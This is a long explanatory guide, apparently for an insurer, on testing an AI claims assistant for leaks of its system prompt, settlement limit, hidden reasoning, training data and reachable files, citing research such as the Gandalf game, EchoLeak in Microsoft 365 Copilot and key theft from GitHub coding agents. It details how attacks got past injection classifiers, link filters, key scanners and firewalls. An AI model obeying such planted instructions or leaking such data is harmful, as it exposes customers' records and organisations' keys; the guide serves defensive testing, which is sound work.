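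Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, asks players to extract a password from a chatbot. Entering the correct password opens the next level, so the game reliably records which attacks worked. For a trial in October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Some levels used a strongly worded system prompt, a check for forbidden words or a second model to detect attacks, and the last level combined all three. All players who reached it had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9 to 6.4 per cent of them, depending on the kind of chatbot, beat the combination.

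Combining defences worked because they caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues replayed a sample of attacks, only 14.5 per cent set off all three defences. They also calculated that locking players out of the game after three blocked messages would have stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that had got past every separate defence, presumably because most people who find a way through have a few messages blocked first.

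The lockout would also have shut out some honest users whose questions looked suspicious. Strong secrecy instructions had a less visible effect, making answers to harmless questions shorter. An insurer that tests a defence should therefore try it on ordinary claims as well as attacks. Handing a claim to a staff member after the second rejected demand is a gentler lockout, because an honest claimant still gets an answer.

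### What newer models give away

The models in those contests are now old, and direct attacks work much less often on recent ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker in August 2026. OpenAI ran the attacks in its own test environments, so the figure is only a rough guide to what the insurer would see. At that rate, if a thousand claimants made ten attempts each, about five attempts would succeed, and the limit would no longer be secret if even one successful claimant posted it online.

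Models are worse at identifying who is entitled to a secret. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) describes tests in which a model should reveal information only to users who give the right password. GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused every direct request without the password, but their accuracy with users who supplied it was often below 85 per cent. Under jailbreaks, some models leaked more, while others refused over half of the users who gave the correct password. A model that refused everyone would get a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks, so testers also need to include users who should get an answer.

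The claims in *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) need more caution. The researchers built an agent that chooses among 28 kinds of approach and learns which ones work on each model. They report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, but they counted a result as a success when different approaches produced matching answers, and for most models they had no true prompt to compare. About 68 per cent of the recovered prompts contained little beyond the model's identity and general rules about being helpful and harmless. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of them never named the right one. A model can evidently repeat the same falsehood in answer to many different questions, perhaps because it learned the falsehood in training. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which tested the method against known prompts.

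A smaller experiment in *Just Ask* is more informative, because it used known prompts on four leading models. Similarity between the recovered and true prompts averaged 0.719 with no defence. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6 per cent, to 0.676, and a detailed description of likely attacks lowered it to 0.587. With Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly increased the similarity.

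These scores compare overall meaning, so a recovered prompt could score well and still lack the one number that matters, and the insurer should check for that number directly. Another useful measure, from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), is how much the recovered prompt improves a later attack.

A model can also give away a number without stating it. For *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues put random numbers in the system prompts of eight commercial models and told the models never to reveal them. All eight refused direct requests. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for a list of four-digit numbers, and trained a small model to work out the secret from the replies. In the best set-ups, it identified every two-digit secret held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With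 four-digit secrets, it was right 82 per cent of the time for Claude and 44 per cent for Gemini. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a model told to protect a number tends to avoid writing it, which distorts the other numbers it produces. More forceful instructions can make the distortion worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, replacing a one-line instruction with a long secrecy policy raised the share of digits recovered from 5 per cent, no better than guessing, to 64 per cent.

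The attack works only if the attacker knows which model the service uses and how many digits the secret has. Open-ended questions revealed almost nothing. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed no leak when the secret had four or more digits. But a settlement limit with only 100 possible values, as in the haggling example, is no harder to find than a two-digit number.

### Testing the settlement limit, then removing it

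Testers with ordinary customer accounts try to extract the planted limit of £4,137. They ask for the assistant's instructions in several languages, request translations and encoded versions, try to get the number a piece at a time, and haggle. They do this in single messages and in long conversations.

The team can look for the less obvious leak by setting up a second copy of the model with a different limit and asking both copies the same harmless questions. If a trained classifier can tell which copy wrote a reply more often than chance, the replies contain information about the limit.

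Passing all these tests would show only that these attempts failed. Moving the limit into the ordinary code that calculates each offer gives stronger assurance. The software then passes an offer to the model only if it is within the limit, and otherwise sends the claim to a member of staff.

Suppose one copy of this new version has a limit of £4,137 and another has £6,000. For a claim worth £2,000, the model receives the same text in both copies, so each possible reply is as likely in one copy as in the other. Because the limit doesn't affect the reply, an attacker can't extract it with any wording, language or statistical method. Haggling doesn't reveal it either, provided the software compares the claimant's demands with the offer for that claim and never with the limit.

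The test also becomes simpler. An engineer runs the same small claims through both copies, records everything that reaches the model and checks that the two records match.

A claimant whose £5,000 claim goes to a member of staff may still suspect that the limit is below £5,000. But each such clue requires a separate claim, and the insurer can make these clues less reliable by sending some smaller claims to staff at random.

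### Hidden reasoning and the training of copies

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold this text or show users only a summary. They do this partly to keep users from seeing private data or dangerous details that the final answer leaves out, and partly to make the models harder to copy.

A rival can send a model thousands of questions and train its own model on the replies, which is called distillation. The rival's model learns more from each example when the replies include the reasoning, because the reasoning shows how the original model broke the problem down and what it worked out at each step.

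In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's exposed reasoning helps train another model. They used openly available models, whose real reasoning they could record. They induced a larger model to write out its reasoning in its visible replies, then trained a smaller model on those replies. Averaged over several benchmarks, the smaller model scored 2.09 times as high as one trained on answers alone and 1.25 times as high as one trained on summaries of the reasoning. By those figures, the model trained on summaries scored about 1.7 times as high as the one trained on answers alone, so a developer that publishes summaries still gives a rival considerable help. Lu and colleagues did not try this on commercial models, whose terms restrict it.

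In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise. They rewrote the reasoning to remove the model's remarks to itself and reorder its intermediate conclusions, while keeping the information a human reader needs. This is a fairly small obstacle for a determined rival, since a large model trained on the rewritten text still scored 46.88 on a mathematics competition, compared with 54.17 for one trained on the original.

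Hiding a model's reasoning only partly protects its developer, even when nothing leaks, because a rival may not need the real reasoning to train its own model. *RECAST* (2026) describes a way to build a substitute from answers alone, and *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier work in which invented reasoning sometimes trained a model better than the original did. In one such experiment, substitute reasoning raised a small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems to 76.0 per cent, from 68.4 per cent when it was trained on answers alone.

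Models' real hidden reasoning leaked in July 2026. To avoid storing this reasoning, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sending it to customers' software as encrypted text, which the software returned with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that this text was not tied to the customer or conversation it came from, and used that flaw to recover readable reasoning from all three companies' models. They had no originals to compare it with, but its length closely matched the amounts of reasoning the companies reported. The attack stopped working after they told the companies. For a lasting fix, the researchers recommend tying each encrypted block to one user and conversation or keeping the reasoning on the company's own servers.

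The same weakness exposed other people's secrets. Software developers often publish records of their work with AI agents, and Panfilov and colleagues decoded the hidden reasoning in 6,708 of these sessions. Nearly 5 per cent contained at least one sensitive item. The items found in real users' sessions included 62 access keys and 33 passwords. Often a user had asked the agent to remove private details, and the agent had listed them in its reasoning while working out what to delete.

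The insurer should therefore delete encrypted reasoning from any log it shares. Leaks can also expose the developer's own secrets. OpenAI, for example, pays outsiders to report certain leaks of its proprietary information.

### Recovering a model's width through ordinary queries

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their designs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could calculate one part of a model's design, its width (also called the hidden dimension). The width is the length of the list of numbers that a model computes just before it chooses the next token. Wider models usually have more parameters, so a rival who knows the width has a rough idea of the model's size.

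In its last step, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, W, to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the width, h, is only a few thousand. The scores therefore cannot vary independently, because every list of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W.

For example, a tiny model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two returns five scores per query. Once two queries have returned lists of scores that aren't multiples of each other, every later list is a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second. An outsider who sees this pattern can conclude that the width is two.

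For a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and arranges the resulting scores in a matrix, Q. Q equals W multiplied by H, a matrix whose columns are the model's hidden lists, one for each prompt. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. It cannot exceed h and in practice almost always equals it. Rounding errors prevent an exact count, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the matrix's singular values, which show how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. From this drop they estimated a width of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose actual width is 2,048.

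Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias, a number that raises a chosen token's score. Carlini and colleagues used this to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bias and compared the logarithms to work out the four scores relative to the reference. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get the full list.

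Finding the width of OpenAI's ada model, 1,024, cost about $1, and finding babbage's, 2,048, cost $2. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the results were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers also spent $4 to recover W itself for ada, though only up to an unknown transformation. They estimated that doing the same for the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not try.

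OpenAI and Google changed their services after learning of the attack. Providers can remove the bias setting, add noise to the scores or stop customers from using the bias and seeing probabilities in the same query. Blocking that combination makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still adjust the bias and see which token the model produces. Carlini and colleagues knew of no way to extend the attack beyond the last layer and saw no immediate practical use for that layer alone.

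The insurer's assistant shows customers only finished text, so this method would not work on it. Customers might still find out which model the insurer rents. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt they had extracted on six candidate models and picked the model whose replies were most like the service's. This identified the correct model for 72 per cent of 60 test services. Someone planning to infer the settlement limit from lists of harmless numbers would first need to know which model the assistant uses.

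## Testing whether a model repeats private training data

The insurer cannot remove private text that the model memorised in training by editing the model's input, as it can with its settlement limit.

An insurer needs to test for this kind of leak only if it or its supplier trained a model on claims, probably by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as ten years of letters to claimants). If the insurer rents a model and software fetches each claim when a customer asks about it, the weights contain no claims, and the insurer can leave these tests to the developer. It should still check its contract, because a developer that trains later models on customers' conversations could put claims into the weights.

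### Why models memorise

Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to each token that comes next in the text. A general grasp of English helps it predict most of an insurance claims letter, but not the policy number. The model can get better at predicting a random string only by memorizing it, so a trained model can contain exact copies of rare strings, which are often the most sensitive part of a document.

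*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models reproduce more of their training text. Models also reproduce a passage more readily if it appeared many times in training or if the prompt includes more of the text that came before it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) found effects of size and repetition in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2's training data included a document that repeatedly listed certain web addresses. The largest version of the model reproduced every tested address that appeared at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none.

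A model can memorise a secret that appears only once in a small data set, because training usually passes over the data several times. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added a single sentence containing a made-up social security number to a collection of financial news. The model they trained could complete the number from its first few digits. Memorisation began during the first pass, and standard methods for preventing overtraining did not stop it.

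### Completing a passage and extracting it

Suppose one of the insurer's training letters begins with Mrs Shah's name and address and ends with her bank details. A tester who has the letter can type the first half and see whether the model produces the second. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls text that a model completes in this way "discoverable", and text that an attacker can obtain without access to the training data "extractable".

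The usual completion test gives the model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The test takes little compute, and it tends to find more memorized text than an attacker who has never seen the document would, because the document's own words make a very good prompt. But some attackers already know part of the text. A fraudster who knows someone's name and address can type those and ask the model to continue.

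A chatbot can pass the completion test and still leak training data. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from it. It completed only 3.5 per cent of them, while a related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75 per cent. Chat training had changed how ChatGPT responded to the prompt but had not removed the text from its weights. An insurer that fine-tunes an open model should therefore also test it outside the chat format, where it continues the text it is given.

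### Measuring exposure with planted numbers

A completion test gives only a yes-or-no result. *The Secret Sharer* offers a finer measure, called exposure, which uses sentences planted in the training data, known as canaries. For example, the tester adds the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and trains the model. The tester then calculates the probability that the model assigns to the sentence with each possible nine-digit number, and ranks these versions from most to least likely.

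exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, the second term is about 10 and the exposure is about 19.9 bits. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of candidates an attacker must try.

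If the correct number has rank 1, an attacker who tries numbers in the model's order will guess it first, so the tester should treat it as extractable. Carlini and colleagues recovered such a number with about 100,000 queries, using a search that followed the most probable digits. An ordinary user might still never see it, because a model's most likely first digit can differ from the first digit of its most likely full number. In one model from that study, the most likely first digit was 0, but the most likely full number began with 2.

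At rank 1,000, the model is unlikely to produce the number by itself. But an attacker who can see the probabilities needs only 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of 500 million without the model. That matters if the attacker can check guesses somewhere, such as on a login page that doesn't limit attempts. A rank of 1,000 is also strong evidence of memorisation, because a random number the model had never seen would have a one-in-a-million chance of ranking that high. An exposure of 1 bit is not evidence of memorisation, because half of all unseen numbers would score at least that.

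The tester should plant several canaries in the training data, some once and others ten or a hundred times. The tester should then train a separate test copy exactly as the insurer will train the real model. The results show how often a detail can appear before the model memorises it. Scoring a billion candidates takes a long time, so the tester can score a random sample and use it to estimate each canary's exposure, a score that rises as the canary ranks closer to the top. These estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum. In experiments with about a billion possible canaries, extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

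Google used this method on Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, and very rare ones showed no sign of memorisation. Models trained on small collections leaked much more. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they looked for.

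The measure can also reveal memorisation that ordinary questioning misses. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes tests on fine-tuned models where comparing probabilities can show that a model rates the planted code as slightly more likely than other codes, even if it never writes it. Most outside testers cannot use this method through a chat window because they see only finished text. The insurer's staff can use it if they run the model themselves or rent it from a service that reports probabilities.

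### From GPT-2 to whole books

The GPT-2 experiment showed that outsiders could extract training data without planting anything in it. Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with the model, then looked for passages to which it assigned unusually high probability. To exclude text that would be easy to predict anyway, they compared these probabilities with those from smaller models or with how much a standard compression program could shrink the passage. They chose 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Sixteen of these contained contact details for private individuals, and one attack produced a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

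ChatGPT seemed safer at first, because when Nasr and colleagues prompted it with random snippets, only 0.02 per cent of its output matched known web text in runs of 50 tokens or more. They then found that asking it to repeat a single word indefinitely could make it stop responding like a chatbot and output training text. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 separate passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte with a larger budget.

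The researchers discovered the attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. It did not work on the other commercial models they tried. A tester who only repeated known attacks would have missed it, which is a good reason to give some testers freedom to experiment.

Researchers have since extracted whole books. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue, and then kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that were nearly identical to the book's text. In the best runs on the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 first needed a jailbreak. The follow-up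 requests cost about $120 for Claude and between $1 and $9 for each of the others.

The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, which made extraction more likely, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text. The results cannot be used to rank the companies, because the four models date from 2025 and were tested with different settings. They do show that a large amount of memorised text can be extracted from a commercial product despite its safeguards.

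A claims letter is less likely than a famous novel to have appeared many times in the training data. But fine-tuning may train the model on each letter repeatedly, and the attacker needs only one line. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) also found that combining attacks across different prompts and model versions could extract up to twice as much training data. The insurer should therefore vary its prompts and test any older version still available.

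But memorised text is not always practical to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. An attacker who prompted the model with the text preceding each passage, and made 100,000 attempts per passage, could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word. Some of the remaining passages were so improbable that generating them would take longer than the age of the universe.

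### Telling a leak from a guess

If the model gives a phone number for Mrs Shah, it may have made the number up, because models can produce new numbers in the right format. When Nasr and colleagues checked ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain personal details, they found matching details in known web text for 85.8 per cent of the outputs. The rest may have been invented or come from pages missing from their collection. A manual web search of another sample found about twice as many memorised passages as their automatic check.

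The insurer has an advantage because it can search its own training letters, but a match may be luck. British mobile numbers have nine digits after the 07, so there are up to a billion of them. If the insurer has 500,000 customers with one number each, a random number has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of belonging to one of them, and 10,000 invented numbers would match about five customers. The tester should check whether the number appears with the right name, and whether the model gives the same answer without the fine-tuning.

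The study closest to the insurer's situation shows why that second check matters. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. The names of patients and other people appeared in the records but not in the plans the model was trained to write. The researchers gave the model the text before each name, plus the name's first letter, and asked it to continue.

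When they counted any name from the records as a match, the fine-tuned model produced 11,754 matches. The original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the records, produced 9,638, presumably by guessing common names or copying names from the prompt. When they counted only the correct name in each place, the totals fell to 91 and 25, and both models produced 15 different names. Fine-tuning had therefore revealed much less than the first count suggests. How often a name appeared in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it, so the insurer cannot assume rarely mentioned customers are safe.

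In ordinary prose, a longer match is stronger evidence of memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict a short passage it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages written later. When it had to produce ten tokens, it correctly completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the later ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore attributable to prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, although repeating a random 16-character canary is convincing evidence by itself.

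Counting short matches can overstate how much a model has memorized, as a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows. The study reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled across 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the text the models were meant to recall. Cooper worked on several of the rival studies, but the criticism is sound, because without a comparison on unseen books nobody can tell how much of the overlap is coincidence. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

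A tester looking for Mrs Shah's bank details should likewise check that the prompt doesn't already contain them, and run the same test on letters the insurer kept out of training.

### What each remedy prevents and costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Some memorisation of repeated passages | Little, and it can improve the model |
| Differential privacy | Any single record having a large effect on the model | Slower training and usually a less accurate model |
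| Output filter | Replies that contain text the filter recognises | Upkeep and some blocked honest replies |
| Keeping private data out of training | Memorisation of everything removed | Work to find and replace the details |

Removing duplicates is worth doing first. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites experiments in which this reduced memorisation by up to ten times and improved the models. But Nasr and colleagues found almost as much extractable text in models whose makers had removed duplicates. They attribute this to a method too coarse to catch every repeat. The insurer could face the same problem, because forty different letters to Mrs Shah are not duplicates even though each may contain her address.

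Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record. Imagine training one model on all the insurer's letters, D, and another on the same letters without one of them, D′. Training includes some randomness, so each data set could lead to many possible models. For every set S of possible models, and with the two data sets in either order, differential privacy requires that:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

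The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 1, including the letter can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ (delta). If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000. The software caps how far each letter can change the weights at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide one letter's contribution.

In *The Secret Sharer*, training with differential privacy reduced a canary's exposure from 31 to between about 1 and 3, but took 10 to 100 times as long. With ε at 1.21, the model's test loss (its error on new text) was 36 per cent higher than without differential privacy. A version with very little noise raised the loss by only about 10 per cent and still stopped extraction, but its ε was so large that the mathematical guarantee was meaningless.

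The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each letter is a record and Mrs Shah has forty letters, the factor for all forty can reach e^40 even when ε is 1, which gives her no protection. The insurer should treat everything about one customer as a single record.

Output filters can miss a secret that appears in an altered form, as they can with system prompts. *Language Model Behavior* cites evidence that models blocked from producing exact copies become more likely to produce slightly altered ones. Ahmed and colleagues also got past some safeguards by asking for shorter replies.

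Developers can also train a model to withhold private details. Szep and colleagues taught models to prefer text with the names masked. In their eight-billion-parameter model, the number of correct names fell from 48 to 3, while the score for writing follow-up plans fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Differential privacy barely changed the number of correct names in that model. These results are encouraging, but ChatGPT's training had also hidden memorised text, which a new attack later extracted, so the insurer should not treat a model's refusal as proof that the data has gone.

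The insurer's most dependable way to stop the model repeating private data is to remove that data before training. Staff can replace names, addresses and account numbers with invented ones before fine-tuning, so the model still learns how to write a claims letter. Automatic tools will miss some details, especially misspelled names and unusual formats, so canaries and completion tests are still useful afterwards. Software can fetch Mrs Shah's file when she asks about her claim, so the assistant does not need to memorise it.

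## Testing whether an assistant leaks the files, records and keys it can reach

If software fetches Mrs Shah's file on request, the insurer has to control who can make it do so and where the contents can go.

Those controls fail in two main ways. In an access-control fault, the assistant fetches something the user isn't allowed to see, such as Mrs Shah's claim when another customer asks for it. In an indirect prompt injection, text planted in an email, web page or code comment makes the assistant send an attacker data that the user is allowed to see. Checking the user's permissions won't prevent this, because a claims handler who asks for a summary is entitled to open Mrs Shah's file.

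### Fetching another customer's file

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public contest in attacking agents, gives a simple example of an access-control fault. The agent, a medical clerk, handles the records of 100 patients. One of its tools returns the record for any patient ID number the model supplies. The system prompt gives the current user's ID and forbids the model to look up anyone else, but the tool doesn't enforce this rule, so contestants only had to persuade the model to enter a different number.

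An engineer can prevent an assistant from leaking other users' records by making the tool that fetches records take the user ID from the login instead of from the model. The model can then request only the current user's record, however the user words the question.

In the insurer's assistant, the same fault would cause a cross-tenant leak. The test plan has testers ask the assistant for one fictional customer's claim from the other's account. They should also send the same request directly to the database tool, bypassing the model. If the tool returns the claim, there is a fault, even if the model has so far refused every such request. One attempt is usually enough because the tool is ordinary software.

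Customers may share other parts of the product too. Some assistants save answers to common questions to avoid running the model again. If the software looks up saved answers by the wording of the question alone, a customer who asks "What is happening with my claim?" could receive the answer meant for the previous customer. Testers should ask identical questions from both accounts, one right after the other. They should test the document search and any long-term memory the same way. If a supplier runs the assistant for several insurers, testers also need accounts at two fictional insurers, because a leak between insurers could show one company's price list to a competitor.

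### Planted text and a way out

An attacker who uses an access-control fault reads the stolen data in the conversation, but one who plants text usually isn't in the conversation and needs the assistant to send the data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, lists the three conditions that make this possible: the assistant has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside world.

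The version of the assistant that claims staff use could easily meet all three conditions. It can query the claims database, it reads forms and attachments from strangers, and it may be able to send email. If the insurer removes any one of these abilities, planted text can no longer make the assistant send customers' data to a stranger. But an assistant that can't read claim forms can't summarise them, so the insurer will usually have to restrict which data the assistant can reach or how it can send data out.

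An assistant can send data out without an email tool. A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read the whole address when a browser requests it. If the model writes a link to an attacker's site with a bank account number in the address, anyone who clicks it sends the attacker the number. Some agents can also open web pages themselves. Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page with instructions in tiny type led the agent to collect passwords and code, then send them out by visiting a malicious site.

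### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that could steal this data after an outsider sent an employee a single email. One of them, Itay Ravia (2025), explains how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

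Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions. The researchers got past it by wording the email as if the instructions were for the employee, with no mention of AI. Copilot would read the email only if its search software matched it to a question, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as leave and staff induction, and put the instructions in every section.

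When an employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot added the email to the model's input along with whatever else it had fetched, which could include other emails, stored files, Teams chats and the earlier conversation. The planted instructions were for Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information and put it in a web address.

Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but it missed links written in a less common format. It also missed images written that way, which a browser tries to load without waiting for a click. Microsoft allowed the page to load images only from approved sites, but one approved Teams address would fetch another web address on request. The researchers used it to pass the data to their own server. In the email, they also instructed Copilot not to mention the email as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

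The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Customers did not have to do anything, and The Hacker News found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

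*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls the attack the first known prompt injection turned into actual data theft from an AI product in use, but Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could steal only limited data. Although the attack is described as "zero-click", an employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

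Several of the weaknesses were in ordinary software, so a tester could look for similar ones without writing a prompt injection. The tester gets a test copy of the assistant to display links and images in every format the page supports, each pointing to a server the team controls. Any request that reaches the server shows a route by which data could leak. The tester should then check whether any approved site will forward a request elsewhere.

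### Coding agents and the keys beside them

GitHub hosts software projects, and its Actions service runs their automated jobs. Some projects use an AI agent there to review proposed code changes or sort reports of problems. On a public project, anyone can submit these, so the agent reads strangers' text while running on a computer that may hold the project's access keys.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed that planted text could make three of these agents reveal keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. This table draws on Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces.

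| Agent | Where the planted text was | Where the keys appeared | Company's response | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed code change | A comment presented as a security finding | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and added warnings to its instructions for users | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of a problem report | A public comment | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
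| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A part of a problem report that GitHub does not display | A file in a proposed code change | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it | $500 |

The attack on GitHub's agent required a project member to assign the problem report to Copilot. The member would have seen only a harmless request. Guan also got past all three protections that GitHub had added outside the model. The first removed keys from the program that ran the agent's commands, but left them in neighbouring programs that the agent could inspect. The second, a scanner, looked for keys in their usual form and missed them once they were encoded. The third, a firewall, blocked most outside sites but had to allow GitHub itself, where the attacker could collect the file.

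Anthropic told Guan that its tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a fair warning for a project that reviews only its own staff's code, but it does not help one that has already connected the tool to strangers' submissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies had published a security advisory, so users of older versions might not have known they were at risk. Not every project was exposed, because GitHub, which Microsoft owns, by default withholds secrets from jobs triggered by code changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a project. Some projects override this default.

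In *Comment and Control* (2026), Fendley, Liu and colleagues investigated how common the problem was. Their tool, JAW, works out how an outsider's text could reach an agent, then plants markers to trace where that text ends up in the model's input. It also checks which actions the agent can actually carry out. A model then writes an attack and revises it after each failure. JAW counts a key as stolen only if the exact key appears, after any decoding, somewhere an outsider could read it. The researchers ran the attacks on private copies of the projects with fake keys.

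An outsider could hijack 4,174 (3.7 per cent) of the 112,568 automated jobs collected from active GitHub projects. The projects were selected for recent activity, not for their use of AI, so the share is probably much higher among jobs that use an AI agent. The vulnerable jobs relied on 15 widely used components, so repairing one can protect many projects.

Fendley and colleagues also compared JAW with two general jailbreaking methods on nine combinations of agent and model. The general methods obtained keys only from the agent that had few restrictions outside the model. JAW succeeded on all nine combinations, with averages ranging from 2.3 to 6 attempts. Without information about what each agent could do, it failed on four. An insurer that wants a thorough test should therefore give its testers a list of the assistant's tools and permissions, since an attacker with enough time could work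 out much of that list.

Blocking individual commands is a weak fix. Guan noted that another command would reveal the same information as the one Anthropic blocked. He recommends allowing only the few commands an agent needs. Google's agent already had such a list, but Fendley and colleagues stole the agent's key using only permitted commands for reading and searching files. Keeping the key away from the agent is safer. *GitInject* (2026) found that an injected coding agent's access to a key depends on whether an earlier step leaves one in the agent's working folder and on which commands the agent may run.

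The insurer should likewise keep its payment key in a separate payment service. That service should check every request from the assistant, because planted text might still cause the assistant to request a fraudulent payment.

### What contests show about success rates

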